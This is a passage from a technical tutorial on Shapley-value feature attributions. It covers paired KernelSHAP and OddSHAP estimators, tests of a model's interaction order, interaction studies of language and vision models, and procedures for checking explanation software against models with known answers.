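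In the benchmark, pairing also wasn't always better than fitting pair terms. For the film reviews and the real estate values, the unpaired second-order fit had about half the error of paired KernelSHAP. The theorem compares two regressions on the same paired sample, but an unpaired sample of the same size contains more independent information. However, the unpaired second-order fit needs enough observations for all the pair terms. In the health survey, the budget was 3,174 for 3,160 terms, and its error was about 90 times that of paired KernelSHAP.

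### OddSHAP

Since even terms cannot affect a paired estimate, a program can leave them out and spend its budget on odd ones. OddSHAP, the method that Fumagalli and colleagues propose in the paper on the odd estimator, does this in three steps:

1. Sample coalitions in complementary pairs and evaluate them.
2. Fit boosted trees to the coalition values, and use the trees to find the largest Fourier terms with an odd number of features.
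3. Fit a regression to the odd part of the game, using all single-feature terms and the selected larger terms.

With $\beta_T$ for the coefficient of $\chi_T$, the attributions are

$$\phi_i=-2\sum_{T\ni i,\ |T|\text{ odd}}\frac{\beta_T}{|T|}.$$

In the running example with its three-way term, feature 1 has a coefficient of −3.5 and the full set has −0.5, so $\phi_1=-2(-3.5-0.5/3)=22/3$.

By default, OddSHAP uses one regression term for every ten coalition values. If the budget is below $10p$, even the single-feature terms would exceed this limit, so the program returns the Shapley values of the boosted trees instead. These are not guaranteed to be exact for pairwise games, because the trees may not fit the game exactly.

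The authors tested OddSHAP on eight games with 14 to 101 features, again with 30 predictions per game. Six are marginal games for XGBoost models, with 50 background rows, and the other two are baseline games for an image classifier and a language model. With about 100 coalition values per feature, OddSHAP had the best average rank of the 11 methods, 1.50. It came first in the four games with at least 60 features and second in the other four. RegressionMSR, which also uses boosted trees but corrects their estimates by sampling, was next with 2.62. LeverageSHAP, an improved version of KernelSHAP, averaged 3.25, and permutation sampling averaged 5.62. In every game, LeverageSHAP's mean squared error was between about 3 and 16 times smaller than permutation sampling's, which supports Mayer and Wüthrich's conclusion about equal numbers of evaluations.

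The average rank needs careful interpretation because OddSHAP selects its interactions with boosted trees, which probably gives it an advantage on the six tree models, and because the ranking has no results for FFD-RD in the four largest games. FFD-RD uses a fixed sampling plan and assumes there are no interactions among five or more features. At the budgets it requires, it was more accurate than OddSHAP on most of the tree models. On the two neural networks, where the assumption fails, its error was 35 to 41 times larger than OddSHAP's.

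Further experiments with 10,000 coalition values support both parts of OddSHAP's design. Unpaired sampling was less accurate in every game. With the default of ten coalition values per term, the selected interactions reduced the error at least sixfold compared with LeverageSHAP, and 62-fold in one game. Allowing one term for every two coalition values led to overfitting. The authors caution that pairing is not guaranteed to help, because it halves the number of rows in the regression. They also recommend capping the number of terms for large budgets, because running time otherwise grows with the cube of the budget.

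### Choosing an estimator

The choice of estimator depends mainly on the expected interaction order and how many coalition values the user can compute. For a marginal game, the results in the table are exact only if every coalition uses the same background rows, because drawing new random rows for each coalition would add noise.

| Expected game | Coalition values | Estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | $p+1$ | One feature order, exact |
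| Interactions stop at pairs | $2p$ | One order and its reverse, or paired KernelSHAP with full rank, both exact |
| A separate pairwise group within a more complex game | $2p$ or more | Paired orders, exact for that group from the first pair |
| Order 3 or 4, known in advance | About $p^2$ | Hu and Wang's formula, exact |
| Mostly three- and four-way interactions, few features | More than $p(p^2+5)/6$ | Paired third-order PolySHAP |
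| Unknown order | $2p$ to $10p$ | Paired KernelSHAP |
| Unknown order | Well above $10p$ | OddSHAP |

If the interaction order is unknown, one paired feature order is a reasonable start because it takes few evaluations. A second takes only $2p-2$ more, and if the two estimates differ by more than rounding error, the game must have interactions above pairs.

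## Finding the interaction order of a black-box model

The short formulas for Shapley attributions are exact only if the game's interaction order stays within a known limit. It makes sense to check the model's architecture first, because some architectures guarantee such a limit. Tests on the model's outputs can show that an assumed limit is too low, but passing them rarely proves that it is high enough.

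### Limits from the architecture

| Model | Highest possible order |
|---|---|
| Additive model | 1 |
| Additive model with pair terms | 2 |
| Tree ensemble | The largest number of different features on any path from root to leaf, which is at most the maximum depth |
| Nearest neighbours, most neural networks | The number of features |

These limits hold for baseline and marginal games on the scale where the model adds its terms. Limits for log-odds do not carry over to probabilities, so anyone explaining a classifier's probabilities should treat the order as unknown.

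In a baseline game, the interaction order of any model is also at most the number of features that differ from the reference point, because a feature that matches it is a dummy. If an applicant differs from the reference applicant in ten of 40 features, 1,024 coalition values are enough for exact attributions, even for a neural network.

### The invariance test

If the architecture gives no useful limit, the next step is to test whether the game is pairwise by computing the four-evaluation formula for several coalitions $S$ and comparing the results. In a pairwise game, they all agree.

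The running example fails this test once it includes $x_1x_2x_3$. For feature 1, the empty coalition gives 8 and $\{2\}$ gives 6, while the correct attribution is 22/3. The estimates from the two coalitions differ, so the game must have an interaction among three or more features.

Feature 1's answer is 8 if $S$ contains both or neither of features 2 and 3, and 6 if it contains exactly one of them. In general, a feature's answers agree on all coalitions exactly when it belongs to no Fourier term with three or any larger odd number of features. A feature that passes the test on every coalition may belong to a four-way interaction, but the four-evaluation formula is still exact for that feature.

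A large game has too many coalitions to test them all, and agreement on a few can be due to chance. If each of the other features is in $S$ with probability 1/2, two random coalitions miss the three-way interaction in the example with probability 1/2, and ten miss it with probability 1/512. Random feature orders, each paired with its reverse, test all features at once. The estimates from each pair depend only on which of the three interacting features comes between the other two, so two such pairs miss the interaction with probability 1/3, and five miss it with probability 1/81.

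Random coalitions are much worse at detecting interactions among many features. Suppose a set of ten features has a dividend $\theta$, and its members have no other interactions. The dividend adds $\theta/2$ to a member's answer if $S$ contains all or none of the other nine, and nothing otherwise. A random coalition meets this condition with probability 1/256, so the answers from random coalitions will usually agree but leave out the member's correct share, $\theta/10$. The empty coalition always meets the condition, so the test should compare its answer with those from several random coalitions.

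The result also depends on which inputs are tested. In the example, the three-way dividend is $(x_1-1)x_2x_3$, which is zero whenever feature 1 equals 1 or either of the other features equals 0. A tree ensemble may contain an interaction that affects only a small region of the data. If 300 randomly chosen inputs all pass, the user can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of inputs would fail the same test.

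### Raising the order until the attributions settle

If the test fails, the order is at least 3, but the test doesn't show how high it is. Hu and Wang propose a search that starts with their formula for order 1, then uses those for orders 2, 4, 6 and so on. It skips odd orders from 3 up because each has the same formula as the next even order. After each step, the search squares the mean absolute change in the attributions, divides it by the attributions' variance, and stops if the result is below a threshold. Formulas for higher orders remain exact for lower-order games, so the attributions stop changing once the search has passed the true order.

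Hu and Wang tried this search on the ten-feature model of order 6 from their timing test, with a coefficient of 0.5, 1 or 2 for the six-way product. The features were independent and standard normal. The threshold was 0.0001, which corresponds to a mean change of 1% of the attributions' standard deviation. They used the feature averages as one reference point and each feature's 97.5th percentile as the other. The table shows the order at which the search stopped.

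| Coefficient of the six-way product | Reference at the averages | Reference at the 97.5th percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 |

All six results are exact, because the formulas for orders 6 and 8 both cover a six-way interaction. Stopping at order 6 means the attributions for order 4 were already close to correct, so the six-way product hardly mattered.

The same product matters much more with the distant reference point. Its six-way dividend is the coefficient times the product of the six features' distances from their reference values. A feature's root-mean-square distance is 1 from the average and about 2.2 from the 97.5th percentile, where the reference value is 1.96. This makes a typical pair dividend about 5 times as large with the distant reference point, but a typical six-way dividend about 113 times as large. An interaction that is negligible when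 the reference is an average case can therefore dominate when it is an extreme one, such as an ideal loan applicant.

With 20 features, the search took 5.4 seconds when it stopped at order 6 and 25 to 27 seconds when it stopped at order 8. Stopping at order 8 takes longer because of the last step, which only confirms the result. Sampling 100 feature orderings took about 5 seconds.

The search can also stop too early. Suppose a classifier outputs the label 1 if at least three of five features take their actual values instead of their reference values. By symmetry, each feature's attribution is 1/5. Adding one feature to the empty coalition leaves the label at 0, and adding the fifth feature to the other four leaves it at 1, so the formulas for orders 1 and 2 both give every feature 0. Order 4 gives 0 as well. The sum check is worth running at every step because it catches this error, where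 the attributions add up to 0 instead of 1.

The average change can be small even when a few rows change a lot. With a threshold of 0.0001, the search could stop even if the attributions changed by a full standard deviation in almost 1% of the rows. Users who need accurate explanations for individual people should also check the largest change. Hu and Wang note that a few features or inputs may settle later than the rest, and suggest continuing the search only for those.

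### The average degree of interaction

For a small number of features, a program can compute every dividend and measure how much interaction a model contains. Bordt and von Luxburg define the average degree of interaction as the average size of a feature set, weighted by the absolute value of its dividend:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\sum_{B\ne\emptyset}|B|\,|\theta_B|\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\sum_{B\ne\emptyset}|\theta_B|\bigr]}.$$

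The dividends come from the marginal game, and the expectation is over the inputs. An additive model scores 1. In the running example, which uses a single input and a baseline game, the measure is $21/17\approx1.24$, and adding the term $x_1x_2x_3$ raises it to $37/23\approx1.61$.

Bordt and von Luxburg compared additive models, boosted trees, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers on four datasets. Two used US census data from California, each with ten features and more than 130,000 people. One task was to predict whether a person earned over \$50,000, and the other was to predict whether their commute took longer than 20 minutes. The other two datasets were German credit records, reduced to ten features, and the Iris flower measurements, which have four.

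The additive models were fairly accurate throughout, although a model with interactions usually did slightly better on the more complex datasets. The average degree varied widely between types of classifier and did not correspond to accuracy. For example, it was very high for the nearest-neighbour classifiers, which were generally less accurate. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that these classifiers are still easy to explain by showing the neighbours that decided the prediction.

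A low average degree does not make the pairwise formula safe, because a feature can still belong to one strong high-order interaction. The dividends themselves are more informative. With the empty coalition, the four-evaluation formula gives each member of a set $B$ half its dividend instead of $1/|B|$, so the error for feature $i$ is

$$\sum_{B\ni i,\;|B|\ge3}\Bigl(\tfrac12-\tfrac1{|B|}\Bigr)\theta_B .$$

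In the example with the three-way term, the error is $4\,(\tfrac12-\tfrac13)=\tfrac23$, the difference between 8 and 22/3. The error is always less than half the sum of the absolute dividends of all sets of three or more features that include the given feature.

### How many samples high-order effects need

Sampling error can make a model appear to have more interactions than it does. In Bordt and von Luxburg's checkerboard experiment, this problem was much worse for a seven-way interaction than for a three-way one.

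The dividend of $k$ features adds and subtracts $2^k$ coalition values. If the errors in these values are independent and have equal variance, the variance of the dividend's error is $2^k$ times that of a single coalition value. A seven-way dividend therefore needs 16 times as many samples per coalition value as a three-way dividend for the same precision. Dividends that should be zero get small random values, and the average degree uses their absolute values, so these errors don't cancel.

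Bordt and von Luxburg saw the same problem in a nearest-neighbour classifier for the commuting data. With 500 samples per coalition value, the classifier appeared to have four- and five-way effects that partly vanished with 5,000 samples. Going from 5,000 samples to all 133,549 training rows changed the overall results very little, but individual high-order effects were still unreliable. The estimate of one four-way effect was 0.0045 with 500 samples, −0.0030 with 5,000 and −0.0049 with all rows.

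A fixed set of background rows prevents some of these false effects, because the resulting game's order cannot exceed the model's. An additive model then scores exactly 1, even with a small background.

### Interactions in language and vision models

Language and vision models can have hundreds of input features, such as words, sentences or image patches, so listing every dividend is impossible. Researchers usually replace absent features with a placeholder and measure one output, such as the logit of a class or the probability of the original answer. They then look for the largest interactions.

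*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) searched for the largest Fourier terms with a method from error-correcting codes that works for about 1,000 features. It reports that the important terms usually contained fewer than five features, but the search was set up for terms of up to about five, so it was unlikely to find much larger ones.

One example in the SPEX paper was a trivial version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is moving away from the five people on the track. In 92.1% of cases, GPT-4o mini wrongly rejected the statement that one should not pull the lever. SPEX found a four-way interaction between both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever" that pushed the model towards the wrong answer. This is consistent with the model reacting to the familiar version of the puzzle.

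In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) needed about a tenth as many model calls. They fitted boosted trees to the model's outputs for randomly masked inputs and read the Fourier terms from the trees. They tested DistilBERT on film reviews, Llama models on questions about text, and CLIP on images with captions. The additive fit stopped improving as they added data, while ProxySPEX continued to improve, so these games are not additive. On the film reviews and captioned images, about 200 Fourier terms fit as well as much larger sets.

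Butler and colleagues also found that the important terms were hierarchical. When they removed one feature from an important term, the remaining set was also among the most important terms more than 80% of the time. This may be partly due to the Fourier basis, in which a single ten-way dividend $\theta$ produces a term of size $\theta/1024$ for every subset of the ten features. The dividends themselves therefore need not be hierarchical.

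Random masks also provide little evidence about high-order dividends. If each word is present with probability 1/2, a ten-way dividend affects only one mask in 1,024. A surrogate can miss it and still fit the masked outputs well, yet Shapley's rule distributes the whole dividend among the ten words. These studies therefore show that a few small interactions explain most of the variation between half-masked inputs, but not that the order is low enough for an exact formula.

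In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for interactions of every size by matching a model's output on all masked versions of a prompt, which is feasible only with few features. They used AND interactions, which require all the features in a set, and OR interactions, which require at least one. A prompt typically had 50 to 150 sizeable interactions. Those that two language models shared tended to involve few features, while those found in only one model involved more features and largely cancelled out in the prediction.

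Lou and colleagues compare these cancelling effects to noise, but the effects can still change the attributions. Suppose one set of four words has a dividend of 8 and a separate set of four has a dividend of −8. The two dividends cancel in the prediction, but the first four words get attributions of 2 each and the other four get −2 each.

High-order effects are also less stable. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) measured how interactions change with small edits to the template around a question. On the ARC question-answering dataset, low-order interactions changed least and high-order interactions changed most. A small change in the template may therefore change a word's attribution considerably if high-order effects make up much of it.

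In *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) measure how strongly two features interact when $m$ other features are present, and use "order" to mean $m$ instead. In the running example with its three-way term, features 1 and 2 have an interaction of 4 when feature 3 is absent and 8 when it is present. Across image, language and point-cloud networks, pairs interacted strongly when very few or nearly all other features were present, and weakly in between. This pattern rules out a purely pairwise game, where the strength would be the same for every $m$, but it does not show how many features the largest interactions contain.

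Most of the language models in these studies are small or old compared with the leading models of late 2026, so the measurements may not apply to the leading models. For a new model, a practical approach is to fit boosted trees to a sample of its coalition values. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) shows how to compute the interactions of such trees exactly in polynomial time. The trees' maximum depth limits the order of the fitted game.

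A user can fit trees with maximum depths of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and compare their errors on held-out coalitions. If the error keeps falling beyond depth 2, the game probably has interactions above pairs. The sample should contain all coalition sizes equally often, because in a ten-player game the ten-way dividend then affects one sampled coalition in 11 instead of one in 1,024. The result is only an estimate, since boosted trees can miss interactions without strong lower-order terms, as Butler and colleagues found in simulations.

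## Testing explanation software on models with known answers

A model with an exact formula for its attributions can also be used to test explanation software, because the correct output is known in advance. The test is fair only if the software's method is meant to produce that output, and many popular methods define a feature's contribution differently.

### Which methods should agree

On additive models, two pairs of methods should match exactly. Centred partial dependence equals the marginal Shapley attribution, and integrated gradients equals the baseline one. Integrated gradients moves the input in a straight line from the reference point to its actual value and accumulates the model's slope along the way:

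$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-z_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(z+t(x-z)\bigr)\,dt .$$

In an additive model, the slope for feature $i$ depends only on $x_i$, so the result is $f_i(x_i)-f_i(z_i)$, provided the components have no jumps. A lookup table has zero slope everywhere except at its jumps, so software that evaluates gradients would return zeros.

The two methods also agree on $x_1x_2$, where both give feature 1 $\tfrac12(x_1-z_1)(x_2+z_2)$. They agree on $x_1x_2x_3$ too, because for products of distinct features the path integral is the same as the arrival-time integral for Shapley values. They differ on $x_1x_2^2$. From a reference point of zero, integrated gradients gives feature 1 a third of the product and feature 2 two thirds, since the square makes the output more sensitive to feature 2 along the path. Shapley's rule gives each feature half, because neither has an effect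 without the other.

The table compares five methods on the running example, with input $(3,2,1)$ and reference point $(1,0,0)$, and on $x_1x_2^2$, with input $(1,1)$ and reference point $(0,0)$.

| Method | Additive version | With $x_1x_2$ | $x_1x_2^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch on one feature at the reference point | 4, 4, −3 | 4, 6, −3 | 0, 0 |
| Switch off one feature at the input | 4, 4, −3 | 8, 10, −3 | 1, 1 |
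| Baseline Shapley | 4, 4, −3 | 6, 8, −3 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Integrated gradients | 4, 4, −3 | 6, 8, −3 | 1/3, 2/3 |
| Slope at the input times the change | 4, 8, −3 | 8, 14, −3 | 1, 2 |

The last method is reliable only for linear functions. It fails even on the additive model, because the slope of $x_2^2$ at 2 doesn't determine how much the term rises from 0 to 2.

Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) prove in *GRANITE* that if two feature-removal methods treat absent features in the same way, their outputs can differ only through dividends of two or more features. If the methods differ only in using the marginal or the conditional game, the disagreement comes from dependence between features. In their example, $3x_1x_2+x_3+2x_4$, $x_2$ is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and $x_4$ depends on $x_3$. Switching on feature 1 alone has an average effect of zero, while switching it off at the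 input removes $3x_1x_2$. Among rows with $x_2=1$, both methods give $3x_1$. Their software looks for such regions. Laberge et al. (2024) also do this in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, dividing the data until the model is approximately additive in each part. Grouping features can also help. Laberge and Ahmad prove in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping* that without interactions between groups, a single explanation is optimal on all the faithfulness metrics they consider.

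Some outputs must be converted before they can be compared. LIME, for example, fits a linear model to predictions near the input and returns its coefficients, which are slopes, not shares of the prediction. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 24 of 25 practitioners said the values from different explanation methods are not directly comparable.

### A test on 2,000 synthetic models

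Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, ran the largest test of this kind covered here. Their "feature-additive" models are sums of terms, some of which combine several features. They tested five explainers:

- partial dependence, evaluated at each input's feature values;
- LIME;
- MAPLE, which fits a local linear model and uses a random forest to decide which training rows count as similar;
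- SHAP, in its KernelSHAP version;
- SHAPR, which estimates conditional Shapley values.

The test used 2,000 generated formulas with between 2 and 1,024 features each. Up to 95% of a formula's features were unused, and each term combined at most three features. The data were independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1.

The explainers return one attribution per feature, but a term such as $x_1x_2$ has a single value for two features. Carmichael and Scheirer's matching algorithm, MatchEffects, links a model term to an attribution whenever they share a feature. Connected terms and attributions form a group, and the test compares the sum of the group's attributions with the sum of its terms. For $x_1x_2+x_3$, it compares the sum of the first two attributions with $x_1x_2$, and the third attribution with $x_3$. If a model's terms connected all the features, there would be only one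 group, and any method with the right total would pass. A second score therefore measures how closely the explainer's effects match the model's.

SHAP came closest to the true contributions on the synthetic models. Every explainer's error grew with the number of features, the interaction order and the number of interactions. The average errors cover different sets of models because the explainers often failed to run. SHAP explained 91% of the models, partial dependence 82%, MAPLE 80%, SHAPR 40% and LIME 39%. LIME appeared to improve as features were added only because it failed on the harder models.

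The second part of the study used real data on Boston house prices, reoffending (COMPAS), home-equity credit (FICO) and handwritten digits (MNIST). The models were spline-based additive models and neural networks with a separate subnetwork for each term, again with some interactions. The table shows the average cosine distance from the true contributions, which is 0 for vectors in the same direction and 1 for vectors at right angles.

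| Data and model | Partial dependence | LIME | MAPLE | SHAP | SHAPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, splines | 0.340 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
| Boston, network | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
| COMPAS, splines | 0.821 | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.000 | – |
| COMPAS, network | 0.328 | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.001 | – |
| FICO, splines | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.003 | – |
| FICO, network | 0.761 | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.001 | – |
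| MNIST, network | 0.660 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.049 | 0.175 |

Carmichael and Scheirer conclude that all explainers eventually fail to attribute importance correctly, especially when features interact.

### Do all explainers eventually fail?

Exact marginal Shapley attributions always pass this test, so the conclusion does not hold for them. Features in different groups never interact, so by efficiency each group's attributions add up to its contribution minus that contribution's background average. Carmichael and Scheirer add this average back before comparing, so the error is zero whatever the interactions within the group. SHAP's errors must therefore come from estimation or from the set-up.

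This argument applies to one of their examples, the formula $x_1+e^{x_4}+\log(x_1x_4)+x_4/x_1$, for which they report that SHAP's combined attribution for features 1 and 4 drifts further from the truth as one feature approaches zero. With only four features, KernelSHAP can evaluate every coalition. The two features that the formula doesn't use get zero, so the other two attributions must add up to the prediction minus the background average. A wrong average would shift their sum by the same amount in every row, so it cannot explain a growing gap. A numerical problem or a fault in the comparison is more likely than a failure of Shapley's rule.

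Each term in the digits network combines two pixels, and paired KernelSHAP is exact for pairwise games once it has enough coalitions. If the software paired its samples and explained the output on the scale where the terms add up, sampling cannot explain the error of 0.049. The error may come from the background, because the study replaced the data with 100 cluster centres.

Much of the error reported for partial dependence may come from a difference in definition, because the paper converts the outputs of the other explainers but describes no centring step for partial dependence. In the additive version of the running example, with background rows $(1,0,0)$ and $(3,2,2)$, the three partial dependence values at the input are 15, 15 and 13, and the model's terms are 6, 4 and −3. The cosine distance between them is 0.43, larger than the 0.340 for the Boston spline model. Subtracting the average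 prediction of 13 gives 2, 2 and 0, the marginal Shapley attributions. Adding back the terms' averages of 4, 2 and −3 then reproduces the terms exactly, so the distance falls to 0. Centring would not remove the errors caused by interactions, because partial dependence sets only one feature at a time to its input value.

SHAPR estimates Shapley values for the conditional game, which differs from the marginal game when features are correlated, so part of its error on the Boston data may come from that difference. The synthetic models have independent features, so the two games coincide, and SHAPR's errors there come from estimating the conditional distributions or from the set-up.

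LIME and MAPLE have real fidelity problems. In the Boston network, MAPLE found no effect for a feature based on the proportion of Black residents, and LIME recovered only the feature's average contribution, while SHAP followed the effect closely. A lender or valuer who relied on MAPLE would have missed the model's use of race. Carmichael and Scheirer also note that some explained curves have the right shape at the wrong height, but this could again be a missing constant.

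The study therefore supports the narrower conclusion that local linear explanations can misdescribe even models that are sums of simple terms, whereas KernelSHAP was nearly exact on six of the seven real-data models. The test compares only group totals, so it does not measure how well any explainer divides an interaction's effect among the features involved.

### When the answer key is the problem

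An earlier benchmark shows that a correct method can score lower when the ground truth is defined differently. In *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021) explained the log-odds of logistic regression and naive Bayes models on 20 datasets. They ranked features by absolute importance and compared these rankings with rankings based on the models' own terms. For logistic regression, the average rank correlation was 0.396 for KernelSHAP, 0.497 for LIME and 0.55 for local permutation importance.

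The benchmark defines a feature's true importance in logistic regression as $w_ix_i$, the weight times the feature value, but the marginal Shapley attribution is $w_i(x_i-\mu_i)$. In its example of a logistic regression trained on the AND function, both weights are 0.422. At the input $(1,0)$, the true scores are 0.422 and 0. If all four inputs form the background, the exact attributions are 0.211 and −0.211, which tie in absolute value. The benchmark would mark this tie as an error, although both sets of numbers describe the same model correctly.

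The definition explains only part of KernelSHAP's low score. Local permutation importance replaces a feature's value with values from other rows and averages the change in the log-odds. For logistic regression, this average is $-w_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, the marginal Shapley attribution with its sign reversed. Because the benchmark ignores signs, exact Shapley attributions with the same background rows would also have scored 0.55. The definition therefore accounts for the gap between 1 and 0.55, but KernelSHAP's further drop to 0.396 must have another cause.

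Sampling is unlikely to have caused the gap, because KernelSHAP's regression fits an additive game perfectly once the sample determines all its coefficients. A different background could explain the gap, and so could the software's optional feature selection, which Carmichael and Scheirer switched off because it would have removed far too many features. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues write that they cannot explain well why permutation importance succeeds, but on these models it computes the Shapley attributions exactly, apart from the sign.

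*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025), a newer benchmark, includes an interaction test that would score exact Shapley values as wrong. The benchmark uses small neural networks built by hand, each with one known behaviour, like unit tests in software engineering. In the interaction test, a category $c$ determines the weight on a number $x$. Suppose the weight is 1 for $c=0$ and 3 for $c=1$, and the input is $x=2$, $c=1$, with a reference point of zero. The prediction is 6. The answer key attributes all 6 to $x$, because it is based on changing $c$ first, while $x$ is still 0 and $c$ has no effect. Shapley values average over both orders, so $x$ gets 4 and $c$ gets 2.

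Captum's Shapley sampler had a mean squared error of 0.073 on this test, while integrated gradients scored zero. On the formula $x(1+2c)$, integrated gradients would give the same attributions as Shapley, 4 and 2. The hand-built network matches this formula when $c$ is 0 or 1, but evidently not at the values in between, which the integrated gradients path passes through. Two networks that agree on every possible input can therefore receive different integrated gradients.

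The AND test separates sampling error more cleanly because its expected answer, an equal share for every feature that differs from the reference point, is also what Shapley's symmetry axiom requires. The errors of 0.010 for Captum's Shapley sampler and 0.355 for its KernelSHAP on the hand-built network are therefore not due to a difference in definition. KernelSHAP's linear surrogate gives exact Shapley values for any game if the regression includes every coalition. Its poor results on nonlinear models therefore come from sampling the coalitions, although Lee and colleagues attribute them to the linear surrogate.

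The benchmark also revealed a discrepancy in widely used software. In one network, some features add the same amount to the score of every class. They cannot affect the predicted probabilities, so their correct attribution is zero, which nobody would have known on a real model. Captum's version of DeepLIFT, a method that compares each neuron's activity with its activity at a reference input, gave them large attributions, with an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that Captum applied to the probabilities instead of the class scores. Explaining the scores reduced the error to 0.991, and applying the normalisation to them reduced it to zero.

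### How much sampling error to expect

Some software is correct on average but noisy, so a test needs to allow for the standard error of its estimates. For a product $x_1x_2$ and $m$ random feature orders, Hu and Wang's standard error is $|(x_1-z_1)(x_2-z_2)|/\sqrt{4m}$.

Hu and Wang compared Captum's sampler with exact attributions on 10,000 inputs, using the pairwise, fourth-order and sixth-order models from their timing tests. Some estimates were far from the exact values with 25 feature orderings, and small errors remained with 100. The errors were larger when the reference point was each feature's 97.5th percentile instead of its average, and they grew with the coefficient of the six-way product.

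The formula shows how much the error should depend on the reference point. For a product of two standard normal features, the root-mean-square error with 25 orders is about 0.10 when the reference point is set at the feature averages and 0.48 when it is set at the 97.5th percentiles. Both errors halve with 100 orders.

In one run on the pairwise model, the estimates for features 5 and 6 were accurate for all the inputs, although their product is as strong as the others. The random orders happened to put feature 5 before feature 6 almost half the time. Hu and Wang point out that another random seed would have removed this even split. The run evidently used the same orders for every input, so a test on thousands of rows can still rely on a single random draw of orders. Repeating the test with different seeds is more informative than adding rows.

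Bordt and von Luxburg trained an explainable boosting machine without interactions on the US commuting data and explained it with the SHAP package's default KernelSHAP. For a feature that encodes the area where a person works, they plotted the attributions over the model's own curve, and the points lay almost exactly on it, including at its steps. KernelSHAP can capture these steps because it compares the model's outputs at actual and background values. A method based on local slopes would miss them.

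A test on an additive model checks the output scale, the background data and the basic arithmetic. It cannot show whether KernelSHAP samples enough coalitions for a model with interactions, because an additive model has no interactions for a small sample to miss.

### A test procedure

Three versions of the running example are enough to find most errors. The input is $(3,2,1)$. The baseline game uses the reference point $(1,0,0)$, and the marginal game uses the background rows $(1,0,0)$ and $(3,2,2)$.

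| Model | Baseline attributions | Marginal attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Additive: $10+2x_1+x_2^2-3x_3$ | 4, 4, −3 | 2, 2, 0 |
| Pairwise: the additive model plus $x_1x_2$ | 6, 8, −3 | 3, 4, 0 |
| Three-way: the pairwise model plus $x_1x_2x_3$ | 22/3, 31/3, −2/3 | 11/3, 31/6, −11/6 |

1. Run all three models with three features. Most Shapley software can evaluate all eight coalitions, so the results should match the table up to rounding.
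2. Add 17 unused features and repeat the tests. There are now over a million coalitions, so general-purpose software has to sample. Give the unused features different values at the input and in the background, so that the software cannot simply drop them. Their correct attributions are zero.
3. Run each model with at least 20 random seeds. The additive results should not change. The pairwise results should not change either if the software samples in complementary pairs, which cancel pairwise errors. With 25 unpaired orders, feature 1's estimates should average 6 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and feature 3 should get −3 every time. No run can give feature 1 exactly 6, because 25 orders cannot split evenly. The closest possible estimates are 5.92 and 6.08.
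4. Check the average and the spread of the three-way results. The average should approach the values in the table as the number of samples grows, and the spread should shrink.

The pattern of a wrong answer often reveals its cause:

| Test | Output | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 6, 4, −3 | The software returns the model's terms without centring them |
| Additive, baseline | 4, 8, −3 | It multiplies the slope at the input by the change |
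| Additive, marginal | 2, 3, 0 | It uses the average row as a single reference point |
| Pairwise, baseline | 4, 6, −3 | It switches on each feature alone |
| Pairwise, baseline | 8, 10, −3 | It switches off each feature at the full input |
| Pairwise, baseline | 7, 7, −3 | It halves the change in the product |
| Pairwise, marginal | 3.5, 4.5, 0 | It shuffles the background columns separately |
| Three-way, baseline | 8, 11, 0 | It uses the four-evaluation formula, which assumes a pairwise game |
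| Three-way, baseline, 20 features | 7.9, 10.9, −0.1 and −0.1 for each unused feature | KernelSHAP uses only the coalitions with one or 19 features |

Three further tests cover choices that cannot be checked with the three main test models. The first tests the output scale with a classifier whose log-odds are $-2+2x_1+3x_2$, at the input $(1,1)$ with a reference point of zero. Attributions of 2 and 3 mean that the software explains the log-odds, while 0.301 and 0.532 mean that it explains the probability. The second tests whether the software uses the marginal or the conditional game by explaining $2x_1$ at $(1,1)$ with a large sample of standard normal features that have correlation 0.8. The marginal attributions are close to 2 and 0, and the conditional ones are close to 1.2 and 0.8. The third uses $x_1x_2^2$ with a reference point of zero to distinguish integrated gradients from Shapley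 attributions, which agree on all three main test models.

Finally, the test should be able to fail. The R-bloggers post on additive models compares several SHAP algorithms in R and Python. The R code stores the boosted-tree results as `tree`, `kern` and `perm`, but the comparison uses `lgb_tree`, `lgb_kern` and `lgb_perm`. R returns an empty value for each missing name, so the code compares empty values and would report a match whatever the algorithms computed. The Python version compares the real results, and they agree. Adding 1 to one attribution before the comparison would have exposed the mistake in the R code.

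## What an exact attribution leaves out

The attributions 6, 8 and −3 are exact for the running example, but they are also exact for the additive model $12+3(x_1-1)+4x_2-3x_3$, which makes the same predictions at the input and the reference point. If feature 1 goes back to its reference value of 1, the additive model's prediction falls by 6, while the running example's falls by 8. A user therefore can't tell from the attributions alone whether 6 is the effect of resetting feature 1.

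The ambiguity grows quickly with the number of features. Once the reference output is fixed, a game on three features has seven free coalition values, and the attributions give only three equations. With 20 features, there are 1,048,575 free values and 20 equations.

Attributions for a second input can help distinguish the two models. If feature 2 is 0 instead of 2, feature 1's attribution drops to 4 in the running example but stays at 6 in the additive model. Changes like this drop cause the vertical scatter in SHAP plots of features that interact.

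### Zero credit for a feature that matters

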